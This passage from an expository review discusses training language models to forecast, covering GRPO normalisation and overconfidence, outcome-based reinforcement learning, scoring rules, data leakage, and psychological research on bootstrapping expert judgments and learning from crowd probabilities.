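| 60% | −0.221 | +0.329 | −0.056 |

On any one question, whether training favours the 10% response or the 60% response depends on luck. Over many events with a 30% chance, training favours the 25% and 35% responses. The 10% response scores above average the seven times in ten that the event doesn't happen, but it scores so far below average the other three times that it ends up slightly below average overall.

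### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO, the most common method for this kind of training, normally also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can push a model toward overconfidence. In the example above, the standard deviation is 0.13 if the event doesn't happen and 0.24 if it does, so the division gives the rarer outcome much less weight relative to the more common one. The averages in the last column become +0.26, +0.30, +0.17 and −0.74. Training now rewards the 10% response, and it favours 25% over 35% although both are equally far from the true probability.

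Bereket and Leskovec show that the effect reinforces itself. As a model's forecasts cluster toward one end of the probability scale, the rewards for the opposite outcome become more spread out, so dividing by that spread reduces the penalty for overconfidence further.

They found the same overconfidence with real laboratory results as in their simulation. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a trait of a cell, then tested it on genes not in the training data.

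| Training method | Expected calibration error | AUC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO with the division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without it | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |

PPO compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, and RLOO compares it with the average reward of the other responses. Neither divides by the standard deviation. Accuracy is nearly the same in every row, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

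Forecasting models behave the same way. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found that after standard GRPO, 39.3% of a model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some responses switched between Chinese and English or became gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such text when they scaled up the training.

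Ye and colleagues compared the two versions of GRPO in their forecasting system AlphaBet, using the Brier score or the logarithmic score as the reward. The division made the probabilities steadily worse with either reward, mainly by worsening calibration. The share of questions on which the model's top answer was right hardly changed.

### A 14-billion-parameter model and a control

For their main experiments, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random forecast date while it was open and supplied news headlines from before that date. They trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from each reward without rescaling the result, worked best. In a second round, they added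 about 100,000 machine-written questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, 10,000 questions | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| ReMax, larger set, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division, larger set | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price on the forecast date | 0.151 | 0.043 |

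The best version beat o1, a much larger model, and closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. It's hard to tell how much the extra questions helped, because the best ReMax result also combines seven forecasts.

Training on news and forecasts might improve a model slightly even if it learned nothing from the outcomes. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, included a control for this. They had two 14-billion-parameter models write pairs of differing forecasts, with reasoning, for more than 9,000 Polymarket questions. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the models to favour the forecast in each pair that was closer to the outcome. They trained the control models on the same pairs with the rankings randomised. The table gives Brier scores on 2,300 later questions.

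| Model | Original | Random rankings | Rankings by outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

A third of Phi-4's improvement came without any information from outcomes. The researchers suspect that the model learned facts from the news articles, since its knowledge cutoff was much earlier than DeepSeek's. That leaves an improvement of about 0.015 in each model due to outcomes, which is good evidence that a model can learn from them.

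Ranking pairs has a similar weakness to the division, because it ignores how much better one forecast was. For events with a 30% chance, a 10% forecast beats a 25% forecast seven times in ten, even though 25% is closer to the true chance. The trained DeepSeek model became bolder. The share of its forecasts scoring below 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, while the share scoring above 0.5, which are bad misses, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%.

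### Questions written from the news

Prediction markets have a limited supply of questions, so several groups have had language models write more from news articles. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used one model to forecast and a separate, fixed model to read later news and record the outcome. The second model never saw the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise to the labels but can't reward the forecaster for agreeing with it. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions, sampling four responses to each and using the logarithmic score as the reward.

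| Forecaster | Brier, 293 Metaculus questions | Calibration error | Brier, 500 machine-written questions | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Same, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The improvement is large, partly because the original model was hardly better than always forecasting 50%. The study doesn't report AUC or test a Platt-scaled version of the original model, so some of the improvement could be a general correction for overconfidence, which Platt scaling can make with only two fitted parameters.

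Yes-or-no questions also give a poor training signal because a model with bad reasoning can still guess the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore wrote most of their questions to require a short answer, usually a name. One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A model that gives the correct answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, probably didn't guess it by luck.

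Open questions need a different score. The model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right, and it earns 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If q is honest, the average reward works out as

q(2q − q²) − (1 − q)q² = q²

A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.0025 on average, barely more than the 0 a model gets for writing "Unknown" with a probability of 0%. After training on this score alone, the model did that on about 40% of questions. When Chandak and colleagues added one point for a correct answer, the average reward for the same guess rose to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by stating its true confidence.

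The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, was trained on about 52,000 open questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On 302 open questions from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size. In a smaller test, training only on open questions raised accuracy on them from 19.3% to 22.4% but didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no Metaculus questions. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with open ones.

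Calibration carried over to other tasks much better. OpenForecaster-8B became better calibrated on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test science and general academic knowledge. None of these tests involves forecasting, so the model seems to have learned something general about when it is likely to be wrong. Chandak and colleagues suggest using the model's confidence to reduce made-up answers, for example by replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

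The model's forecasts became more consistent overall, but not in every respect. Across ten checks of logical consistency on questions about events up to 2028, violations fell overall by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, according to the paper's detailed results, though its main text gives 44% and 19%. Violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% rose by 46% and 37%.

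### Larger models and models that search

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a larger effort from March 2026. Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 machine-written questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. Research agents gathered the background for each question beforehand. The model described several scenarios for when the event might happen, and the forecast was the combined probability that it would happen before the deadline.

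Forecasts were graded with a logarithmic score, rescaled so that a constant forecast of 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 (a fall in log loss from about 0.43 to 0.38), slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the rate at which similar questions had resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Without the background research and the scenario tool, training added 3 points instead of 7.

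The lead over Gemini 3 Pro may be inflated because the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, while the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. The model could have learned about the test period from training questions set during or after it. Turtel and colleagues' experiments with a 14-billion-parameter model avoided this problem by starting the test period after the last training question had resolved.

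In most of these studies, the model only interprets news that someone else has collected. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, to do its own searching and to forecast each event on several dates. Their Brier score adds the errors over all possible answers and can reach 2. Equal probabilities for every answer would have scored 0.771, and the original model scored 0.731. Training on one date per event improved this to 0.668, and training on several dates to 0.626. The additional dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled.

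They also separated finding evidence from interpreting it by giving the same articles to different models. Other models scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with articles the trained model had found than with articles the original model had found. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. The trained model still had a worse logarithmic score than the crowd.

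Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model with live web search on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%, even though its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per response.

### The choice of scoring rule

All strictly proper scoring rules have the same best answer, so with unlimited data and perfect optimisation it wouldn't matter which one a developer used. To see whether it matters in practice, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news questions with five different rules and kept the data and settings the same. Besides the logarithmic and Brier scores, they tried the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. These are the results on 965 later questions:

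| Reward | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training with any of the five rules beat no training, and accuracy was almost the same with the logarithmic and Brier scores. The logarithmic reward led to better calibration and the Brier reward to better discrimination. A statistical breakdown of the errors fits this pattern, since it attributes greater use of information to the Brier-trained model and less random variation to the log-trained model. That contrast persisted when the researchers repeated both runs with three random seeds, but the small differences in overall scores did not. The other three rules had only one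 run each.

If the difference in discrimination is real, the Brier score is probably the better reward for a developer who plans to recalibrate the model afterwards, since recalibration can fix calibration but not the order of the forecasts. Mantic also found that training was more stable with the Brier score. This is likely because the Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so a single surprising outcome has less influence than under the logarithmic score.

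Beta(8,8) did worst on calibration, perhaps because it scores forecasts of 5% and 15% almost the same, and only 28.5% of the test events happened. The model trained with it also wrote nearly six times as much text per response as the log-trained one, so the runs used unequal amounts of computing power.

### Whether one outcome is too noisy

Models trained only on outcomes have beaten o1 and Qwen3-235B, and the control with random rankings shows that the outcomes themselves contributed. Levy argued that noisy outcomes were the main reason other researchers' small forecasting models hadn't beaten much larger ones. These results show that the strong form of that objection is wrong. Levy's own outcome-trained models ended up predicting 50% for every question, but that experiment had other faults.

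A weaker form of the objection still holds, because noise limits how fine a distinction a model can learn. If events have a true probability of 30%, a 25% forecast has a better Brier score than a 10% forecast by 0.0375 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The average difference reaches twice its standard error after about 54 similar questions. Distinguishing a 25% forecast from a 28% forecast by the same standard requires nearly 700 questions.

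Errors that a model makes on every subject are therefore easy to correct. If it is overconfident about everything, thousands of questions count as similar, and their outcomes soon reveal the problem. Outcomes are much less useful for learning how often coalition governments in one country survive a budget dispute, because few questions bear on that. The experiments fit this fairly well. Calibration improved in nearly all of them, the improvement carried over to science questions, and most of AlphaBet's improvement came from better use of the same articles. But AUC also rose from 0.725 to as much as 0.751, so models learned something about which events were more likely.

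Writing more questions reduces the noise, and so does using open questions that are hard to answer correctly by luck. Forecasting the same event on more dates helps less than making the same number of forecasts about different events, because each event has only one outcome. AlphaBet's 3,965 training forecasts, for example, cover only 1,028 events.

An outcome also contains very little information about which part of a response was good. Lee and colleagues warn that a model can earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without learning to reason properly, and Xu and colleagues write that outcome rewards may encourage reasoning that rationalises the result. Training on crowd probabilities has the same problem, because it also scores only the final number.

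Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. None of these studies measured that tradeoff by training the same model on the same questions with each target. Dai and colleagues came closest, and found that human forecasts alone worked about as well as outcomes, but they trained a small calibrator and used some prices from after the decisive news. Turtel and colleagues used Polymarket questions, which would suit a direct comparison because the exchange keeps price histories, but they used market prices only to benchmark the finished models. The successes of outcome training therefore don't show that outcomes are better training targets than crowd probabilities.

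### What outcomes require

Unlike training on crowd probabilities, training on outcomes needs thousands of questions that have already resolved. They must have resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, so that the answers aren't in its earlier training data. Some of these questions become useless for a newer model with a later cutoff. Lee and colleagues suggest adding questions about older events that the model recalls poorly.

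It isn't always clear when a model's knowledge ends. Alibaba gave no official date for its Qwen3 models, and when asked, the models most often answered October 2023 or June 2024. To be safe, Chandak and colleagues tested only on events after the models' release in April 2025. *Future-as-Label* also used a Qwen3 model, and its test questions start in February 2025, so the model may have seen some of the outcomes. The untrained model would have benefited equally from any outcomes it remembered, but training could also have taught the model to rely on its memory.

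Questions can also leak their answers. More than 40% of the machine-written questions that Chandak and colleagues first selected contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their model worse, probably because it learned to look for the answer instead of forecasting. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which they had removed only the leaks. This curation is a central part of the argument in *Curating the Future*, the 2026 version of the paper.

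Even selecting only resolved questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in June, including some that ask whether an event will happen by December. Most of those will have resolved yes, because they usually can't resolve no until December. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in their Polymarket test set by including only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, but they didn't apply this rule to the training questions.

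Resolved questions are also unevenly spread across topics. *OpenForecaster*, an online summary by Chandak and colleagues, notes that 81% of the questions in one benchmark built from Kalshi markets are about sports. A model trained on such a set may learn a lot about sports but little about forecasting in general.

Finally, outcomes take time to arrive, and the questions in the scoring-rule study were about events only 7 to 90 days ahead. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that forecasts live events, waits for the outcomes and updates the model every day. Waiting for live outcomes removes most of the risk of leaked answers, but an eight-day run like the paper's can't include outcomes that take months to settle. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) instead uses rubric rewards on questions that are still open during training.

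## What can be learned from judgments whose reasons are unstated

A model trained on either outcomes or crowd probabilities gets one number per question and no explanation of it, but a crowd probability reflects some human thinking. Psychologists have studied for decades how much of an expert's skill a simple formula can recover from the expert's answers alone. Their results are a useful guide to what a model can learn from judgments without reasons.

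### Three kinds of tacit reasoning

A consideration is part of the tacit reasoning behind an estimate if it affected the estimate but wasn't recorded with it. Often the forecaster knows the reason and just doesn't write it down. For example, someone who cuts a ceasefire forecast from 30% to 24% after reading about postponed talks could give that reason if asked.

Other reasons go unstated because the judge can't put them into words. An experienced diplomat might read an announcement and feel that it isn't serious, without being able to say why. Asking may not help, because the diplomat could offer a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the judgment.

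In a crowd, the reasons can also be scattered, so that no one holds them all. Suppose one trader has noticed troop movements and another has read a state budget that assumes a further year of war. Both buy "no" shares, and the price reflects both pieces of evidence, although neither trader knows what the other found. A market price is tacit in this sense even if every trader could explain every trade. Interviewing them all would produce a list of separate reasons, and someone would still have to work out how much those reasons overlap and what they imply together.

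A comment box would capture the reason in the case of the postponed talks, but little of the diplomat's reasoning and only fragments of the traders'. All three cases look the same in the training data, which contains only probabilities. A model can learn from the probabilities in any of them, provided that they vary systematically with something in its input.

### Replacing an expert with a formula

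Judgmental bootstrapping (no relation to the statistical resampling method) is the oldest way of learning from judgments without stated reasons. A researcher records an expert's judgments on many cases, along with the numerical facts, or cues, that the expert saw. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of the cues to the judgments, not to the actual outcomes, and uses that formula in place of the expert.

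Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with formulas fitted to their ratings. The psychologists rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, seeing only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Each patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical formula's correlation was 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

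Psychologists at the time believed that telling the two conditions apart depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum can't represent. The formulas therefore reproduced much of the psychologists' judgment without following the reasoning the psychologists would probably have described.

Goldberg explains the gain with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

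judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Here Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own ratings. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between what they leave unexplained, so it captures any valid thinking that isn't linear. Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings and fitted a formula to the average:

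| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Rₑ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the formula | 0.31 | 0.33 |

For the typical psychologist, an Rₛ below 1 cuts the linear part of accuracy from about 0.31 to 0.24. Much of that loss comes from inconsistency, since a tired psychologist may rate the same profile differently. Nonlinear thinking adds back only about 0.05, so the formula is still more accurate than the psychologist. For the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings, the loss is only about 0.04 and the nonlinear part again adds about 0.05, so the formula is slightly less accurate than the ratings it came from.

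The second column applies to crowd probabilities, which are already averages. Bootstrapping a single expert mostly removes inconsistency, and averaging does that too, which limits how far a model could outperform the crowd in this way. A neural network can at least keep the nonlinear part of the judgments, which a weighted sum leaves out.

### How little the expert's weights mattered

Goldberg argued that the formula keeps the expert's policy and removes the expert's inconsistency. Dawes had argued the same, but a year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he wrote, "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to build formulas with random weights, with only the direction of each cue fixed in advance, so that a higher exam score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. These formulas did about as well as those fitted to experts.

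*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the full comparison, which comes from work Dawes published with Corrigan in 1974. The figures are average correlations with the truth, and those for random weights are averaged over 10,000 formulas per task.

| Task | Judge | Formula fitted to judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
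| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The fourth task is Dawes' own study of admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. The cues were an applicant's exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college. The test was how well each method predicted the faculty's opinion of the student some years later. Simply adding up the three standardised cues worked much better than the admissions committee. The committee's 0.19 rests on only 23 students, so it could easily be off by 0.2. The grade predictions are firmer evidence. In that task, 80 Illinois graduate students each predicted the grades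 of 90 others from ten cues, and every student's formula was more accurate than the student's own predictions.

Random weights work because very different weights give similar answers when each weight has the correct sign. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. So in these studies, the judges' numbers added little to the formulas beyond the sign of each weight, which an outsider could usually have guessed.

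### Cues that never reach the formula

According to Dawes, people are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining that information. For example, Einhorn studied 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Doctors described features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. A model trained only on the severity ratings would have learned nothing useful about survival, because the doctors' knowledge was in the features they recorded, which the training data would have left out.

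Someone also has to choose the right cues for the formula. In the studies that Dawes reviewed, the judge and the formula worked from the same list of numbers. A clinician who meets the patient may notice things that aren't on any list, and Dawes points out that the comparisons left these out. The form of the cues also matters. Dawes knew of one published failure of bootstrapping, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the formulas modeled on them were right 72% of the time. Several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after Goldberg rescaled them, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they were modeled on.

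Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled almost 320,000 individual judgments from 259 tasks in 78 papers. Average accuracy was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for formulas fitted to their judgments. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. The 0.64 is probably slightly too high, because it was calculated as G × Rₑ rather than by testing the formulas on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticizes earlier reviews for not correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the underlying studies. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies of aggregate judgments, so Goldberg's average of 29 psychologists remains the closer analogue to a crowd.

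Their most useful result for forecasting is that C averaged 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find or infer the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that judges were using information that the investigators' formulas lacked. Among tasks with more than three cues, judges who found their own cues were also more accurate, at 0.62 against 0.46 for judges who received them. The comparison is loose because the studies and tasks differed. But forecasters on Metaculus or Polymarket always find their own cues, and bootstrapping had a smaller advantage when judges did so.

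### Predicting slow judgments

Language models can read the question, so nobody has to code the cues as numbers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, hoped to use this ability to predict judgments that take people several minutes. In their estimation task, people gave the probability that a claim about a quantity was true, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In a second task, people judged the probability that a politician's statement was true and could search the web. Each person answered quickly and then had two further periods to revise the answer. The three stages of the estimation task lasted 15, 60 and 180 seconds.

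More than 800 volunteers made about 25,000 judgments, and the researchers tried to predict the slow judgments they had held back. The table gives the mean squared error when all the slow judgments in the training data were available.

| Method | Political statements | Estimation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Neural network with learned profiles of people and questions | 0.130 | 0.136 |
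| Regression on other judgments of the same question | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Average judgment, given the right answer | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| The right answer with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

The regression was the best real method on both tasks. It ignored the wording of the question and pooled other people's judgments about it, so it can't make predictions for a question that nobody has answered yet. The researchers recognised the importance of this limitation. They also tried language models, but with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models overfitted.

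The last row shows how different predicting judgments is from predicting the truth. People hedge, so a program that gave every right answer with certainty would have predicted their judgments much worse than one that always answered 50%.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset was a poor test, because the slow judgments were only slightly more accurate than the fast ones and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Their result also comes from 2018 language models, so it doesn't show that today's models would fail on the same data. It does show that a small set of judgments without reasons can be too little to learn from.

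### Probabilities for pairs of sentences

A year later, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, had more success with a simpler kind of judgment. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The usual labels are "entailed", "contradicted" and "neutral", but pairs of sentences with the same label can differ widely in probability. For example, two pairs labelled "neutral" both begin with a man singing into a microphone. People put the chance that he is performing a song at 95% and the chance that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%.

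Chen and colleagues asked online workers for probabilities on 61,597 such pairs. Two or three workers rated each pair on a slider that allowed fine distinctions near 0% and 100%. The researchers then trained BERT, a language model from Google, to predict the average rating for each pair, without giving it any reasons or correct answers.

| Training data | Correlation with people's probabilities |
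| --- | --- |
| 55,517 probabilities, second sentence only | 0.41 |
| About 500,000 category labels | 0.50 |
| 55,517 probabilities | 0.63 |
| Category labels, then probabilities | 0.66 |

For training, each category label was converted to the average probability for its category, such as 42.5% for "neutral". About 55,000 bare probabilities were considerably more useful than nine times as many category labels, at least for predicting probabilities. On a separate set of pairs, the model trained only on probabilities scored 0.64, while the average of three new workers' ratings scored 0.70. The human score is low because averages of two or three ratings are noisy. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) has a much smaller dataset of 210 items, but with 25 to 30 ratings for each.

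This probably worked better than predicting slow judgments partly because the workers and the model saw only the two sentences. The workers otherwise relied on common knowledge, some of which BERT had picked up from its earlier training on text. People checking political claims had searched the web, and no algorithm received what they found. The two studies also differ in the amount of data and the quality of the language model, so this can't be the whole explanation.

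The first row of the table is less encouraging, because a model that never saw the first sentence still reached a correlation of 0.41, even though the task was to judge how likely the second sentence is given the first. Some of what the full model learned may also have had nothing to do with how the two sentences relate. For the pair "A race car sits in the pits" and "The car is going fast", people's average estimate was almost zero, while the full model's was 72%. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to associate race cars with speed and had missed the words about the pits.

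### The argument from ambiguity

The race car illustrates a general argument against training on unexplained numbers. The argument assumes that many ways of reasoning produce the same numbers on any limited set of questions. The random-weight formulas support this, since thousands of them agreed closely with one another and were about equally accurate. It also assumes that training leads the model to one way of reasoning, and that a target made up only of judgments doesn't favour the one the crowd used. Which one the model learns depends on what it already knew and on which pattern reduces the loss most easily. That pattern may rely on a cue that only happens to accompany the crowd's real reasons. If so, the model will go wrong when the cue and the reasons no longer occur together, and testing it on questions like those in training won't reveal the problem beforehand. D'Amour, Heller and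 colleagues (2020) call this kind of problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Suppose a crowd gives a ceasefire a 60% chance when the two governments have agreed to talk and 10% otherwise, and nearly all the talks in the training data took place in Geneva. A model could learn to say 60% whenever an article mentions Geneva. That rule would fit the training data almost perfectly, but it would give the wrong forecast when the governments hadn't agreed to talk and an article mentioned Geneva for another reason, such as a motor show.

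The argument's premises are sound, but its conclusion is weaker than it may seem. Ways of reasoning that agree on 1,000 similar questions may disagree on 10,000 varied ones, and each disagreement is a chance for training to correct the model. If two ways of reasoning agreed on every possible question, the model would be equally accurate whichever it learned. The argument therefore depends on whether the training questions are varied enough to include those on which the ways of reasoning disagree.

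It also applies at least as strongly to outcomes. Take a training question that mentions Geneva although no talks are planned. The Geneva rule gives 60% and the correct rule gives 10%, so with either target the Geneva rule's squared error is higher by 0.25 on average. The standard deviation of that difference is 0.10 if the target is a crowd probability with ten points of random noise, and 0.30 if it is an outcome, because one time in ten the ceasefire happens anyway and the Geneva rule looks better. One such question is therefore fairly clear evidence against the Geneva rule with a crowd probability, but weak evidence with an outcome. If the data contain no such questions, neither target helps, whereas a single rationale that mentioned the talks might.

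Developers can also create exceptions without asking anyone for reasons. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025), a successor to the work on sentence pairs, adds examples in which a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely, and trains the model to move its probability in the right direction. A pair of questions about the same race car, one with the car in the pits and one with it on the track, would show which words matter. Crowd forecasts contain natural pairs of this kind because the probability for a question changes after each piece of news, but these pairs help only if the model is given the news.

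### Evidence the crowd had and the model lacks

Forecasters read social media, subscribe to newsletters and talk to well-informed people, while a model in training gets perhaps ten articles. When the crowd's forecast changes because of evidence outside those articles, the training target changes for a reason that is missing from the model's input. This only adds label noise if the missing evidence is unrelated to anything in the articles, but it does more harm if the evidence tends to coincide with something in them.

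Imagine a ceasefire market that stands at 30% on most days. On a quarter of days, a leaked document circulates among traders and the price drops to 10%. The leaks never appear in the model's articles, but governments respond to them, so a spokesperson's denial appears in the articles on 80% of days with a leak and on 20% of other days. The average price is then

with a denial: (0.20 × 10% + 0.15 × 30%) / 0.35 ≈ 19%

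without a denial: (0.05 × 10% + 0.60 × 30%) / 0.65 ≈ 28%

A model trained on these prices learns to treat a denial as evidence against a ceasefire. Given only the articles, this is correct, since 19% is the best estimate of the price on a day with a denial. But no trader sold because of a denial, and the pattern holds only while the spokespeople keep their current habits. If they start issuing denials every day, the model's forecast will fall to 19% while the average price stays at 25%. On days without a leak, the forecast will be 11 points too low.

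If the leaks were genuine, a model trained on outcomes would learn the same pattern as one trained on prices, because ceasefires would be rarer after leaks. If the leaks were fakes that fooled the traders, a model trained on outcomes would eventually learn that ceasefires were no rarer after them, while a model trained on prices would learn the traders' mistake.

Nobody has measured how often this happens in forecasting data, and doing so would be hard. For the unexplained fall from 30% to 24% on the Metaculus ceasefire question, a search of that week's news would turn up a dozen possible causes. Sudden jumps are easier to deal with than slow drifts over several weeks, because a jump is a clear sign that a source may be missing. If a price moves 20 points in an hour and none of the model's articles mentions anything new, a developer can look for the missing source or drop the example.

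## What changes when reasons are added

A single sentence of explanation from a forecaster who cut an estimate from 30% to 24% could show a developer why the crowd's estimate changed. How much a model learns from that sentence depends on how the developer uses it.

One option is to give the model the forecaster's rationale along with the question and the news, and train it to predict the probability or the outcome. The model then needs a rationale for every new question too. Dai and colleagues tried this approach with rationales from a language model, and their calibrator hardly improved.

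The model can also be trained to write the rationale before the number, so nobody has to supply reasons when it forecasts. Writing the rationale also gives the model more steps of computation before it produces the number. However, standard fine-tuning weights every token equally. If a rationale has 60 words and the forecast has one or two, over 95% of the training signal comes from the wording of the rationale.

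A developer can instead have the model write its own reasons, then grade or filter them. This works even when the crowd probabilities came without reasons.

### Using the crowd's number to filter reasons

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used crowd probabilities as such a filter. Their system searched for news, summarised it and prompted language models to reason in writing before giving a forecast. The best prompt had the model restate the question, argue for both answers, weigh the arguments, check for overconfidence and consider how often similar events had happened.

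To create training data, they ran the system on 3,762 resolved questions from five forecasting sites. They collected 16 attempts per question by combining two sets of articles, four prompts and two models (GPT-4 and Claude 2.1). They kept an attempt only if its forecast had a better Brier score than the crowd's forecast and was within 15 percentage points of the crowd's forecast. Without the second condition, the filter would have favoured overconfidence, because the boldest forecast on the right side always gets the best score. As a further precaution, they replaced each remaining forecast with the average of that forecast and the crowd's.

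On the ceasefire question, the crowd's forecast was 30% and there was no ceasefire, so the filter would keep attempts that ended between 15% and 30%. An attempt that ended at 20% would become a training example with a target of 25%, while the filter would discard attempts that ended at 10% or 35%. If there had been a ceasefire, it would have kept attempts between 30% and 45%. The filter therefore requires the outcome as well as the crowd's forecast.

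The final number in each example is within 7.5 points of the crowd's, so most of any crowd bias remains. Suppose the market probability is 70% when the true probability is 83%, as Le estimated for some political contracts. If the surviving forecasts are spread evenly over the permitted range, the average target is only about 72%.

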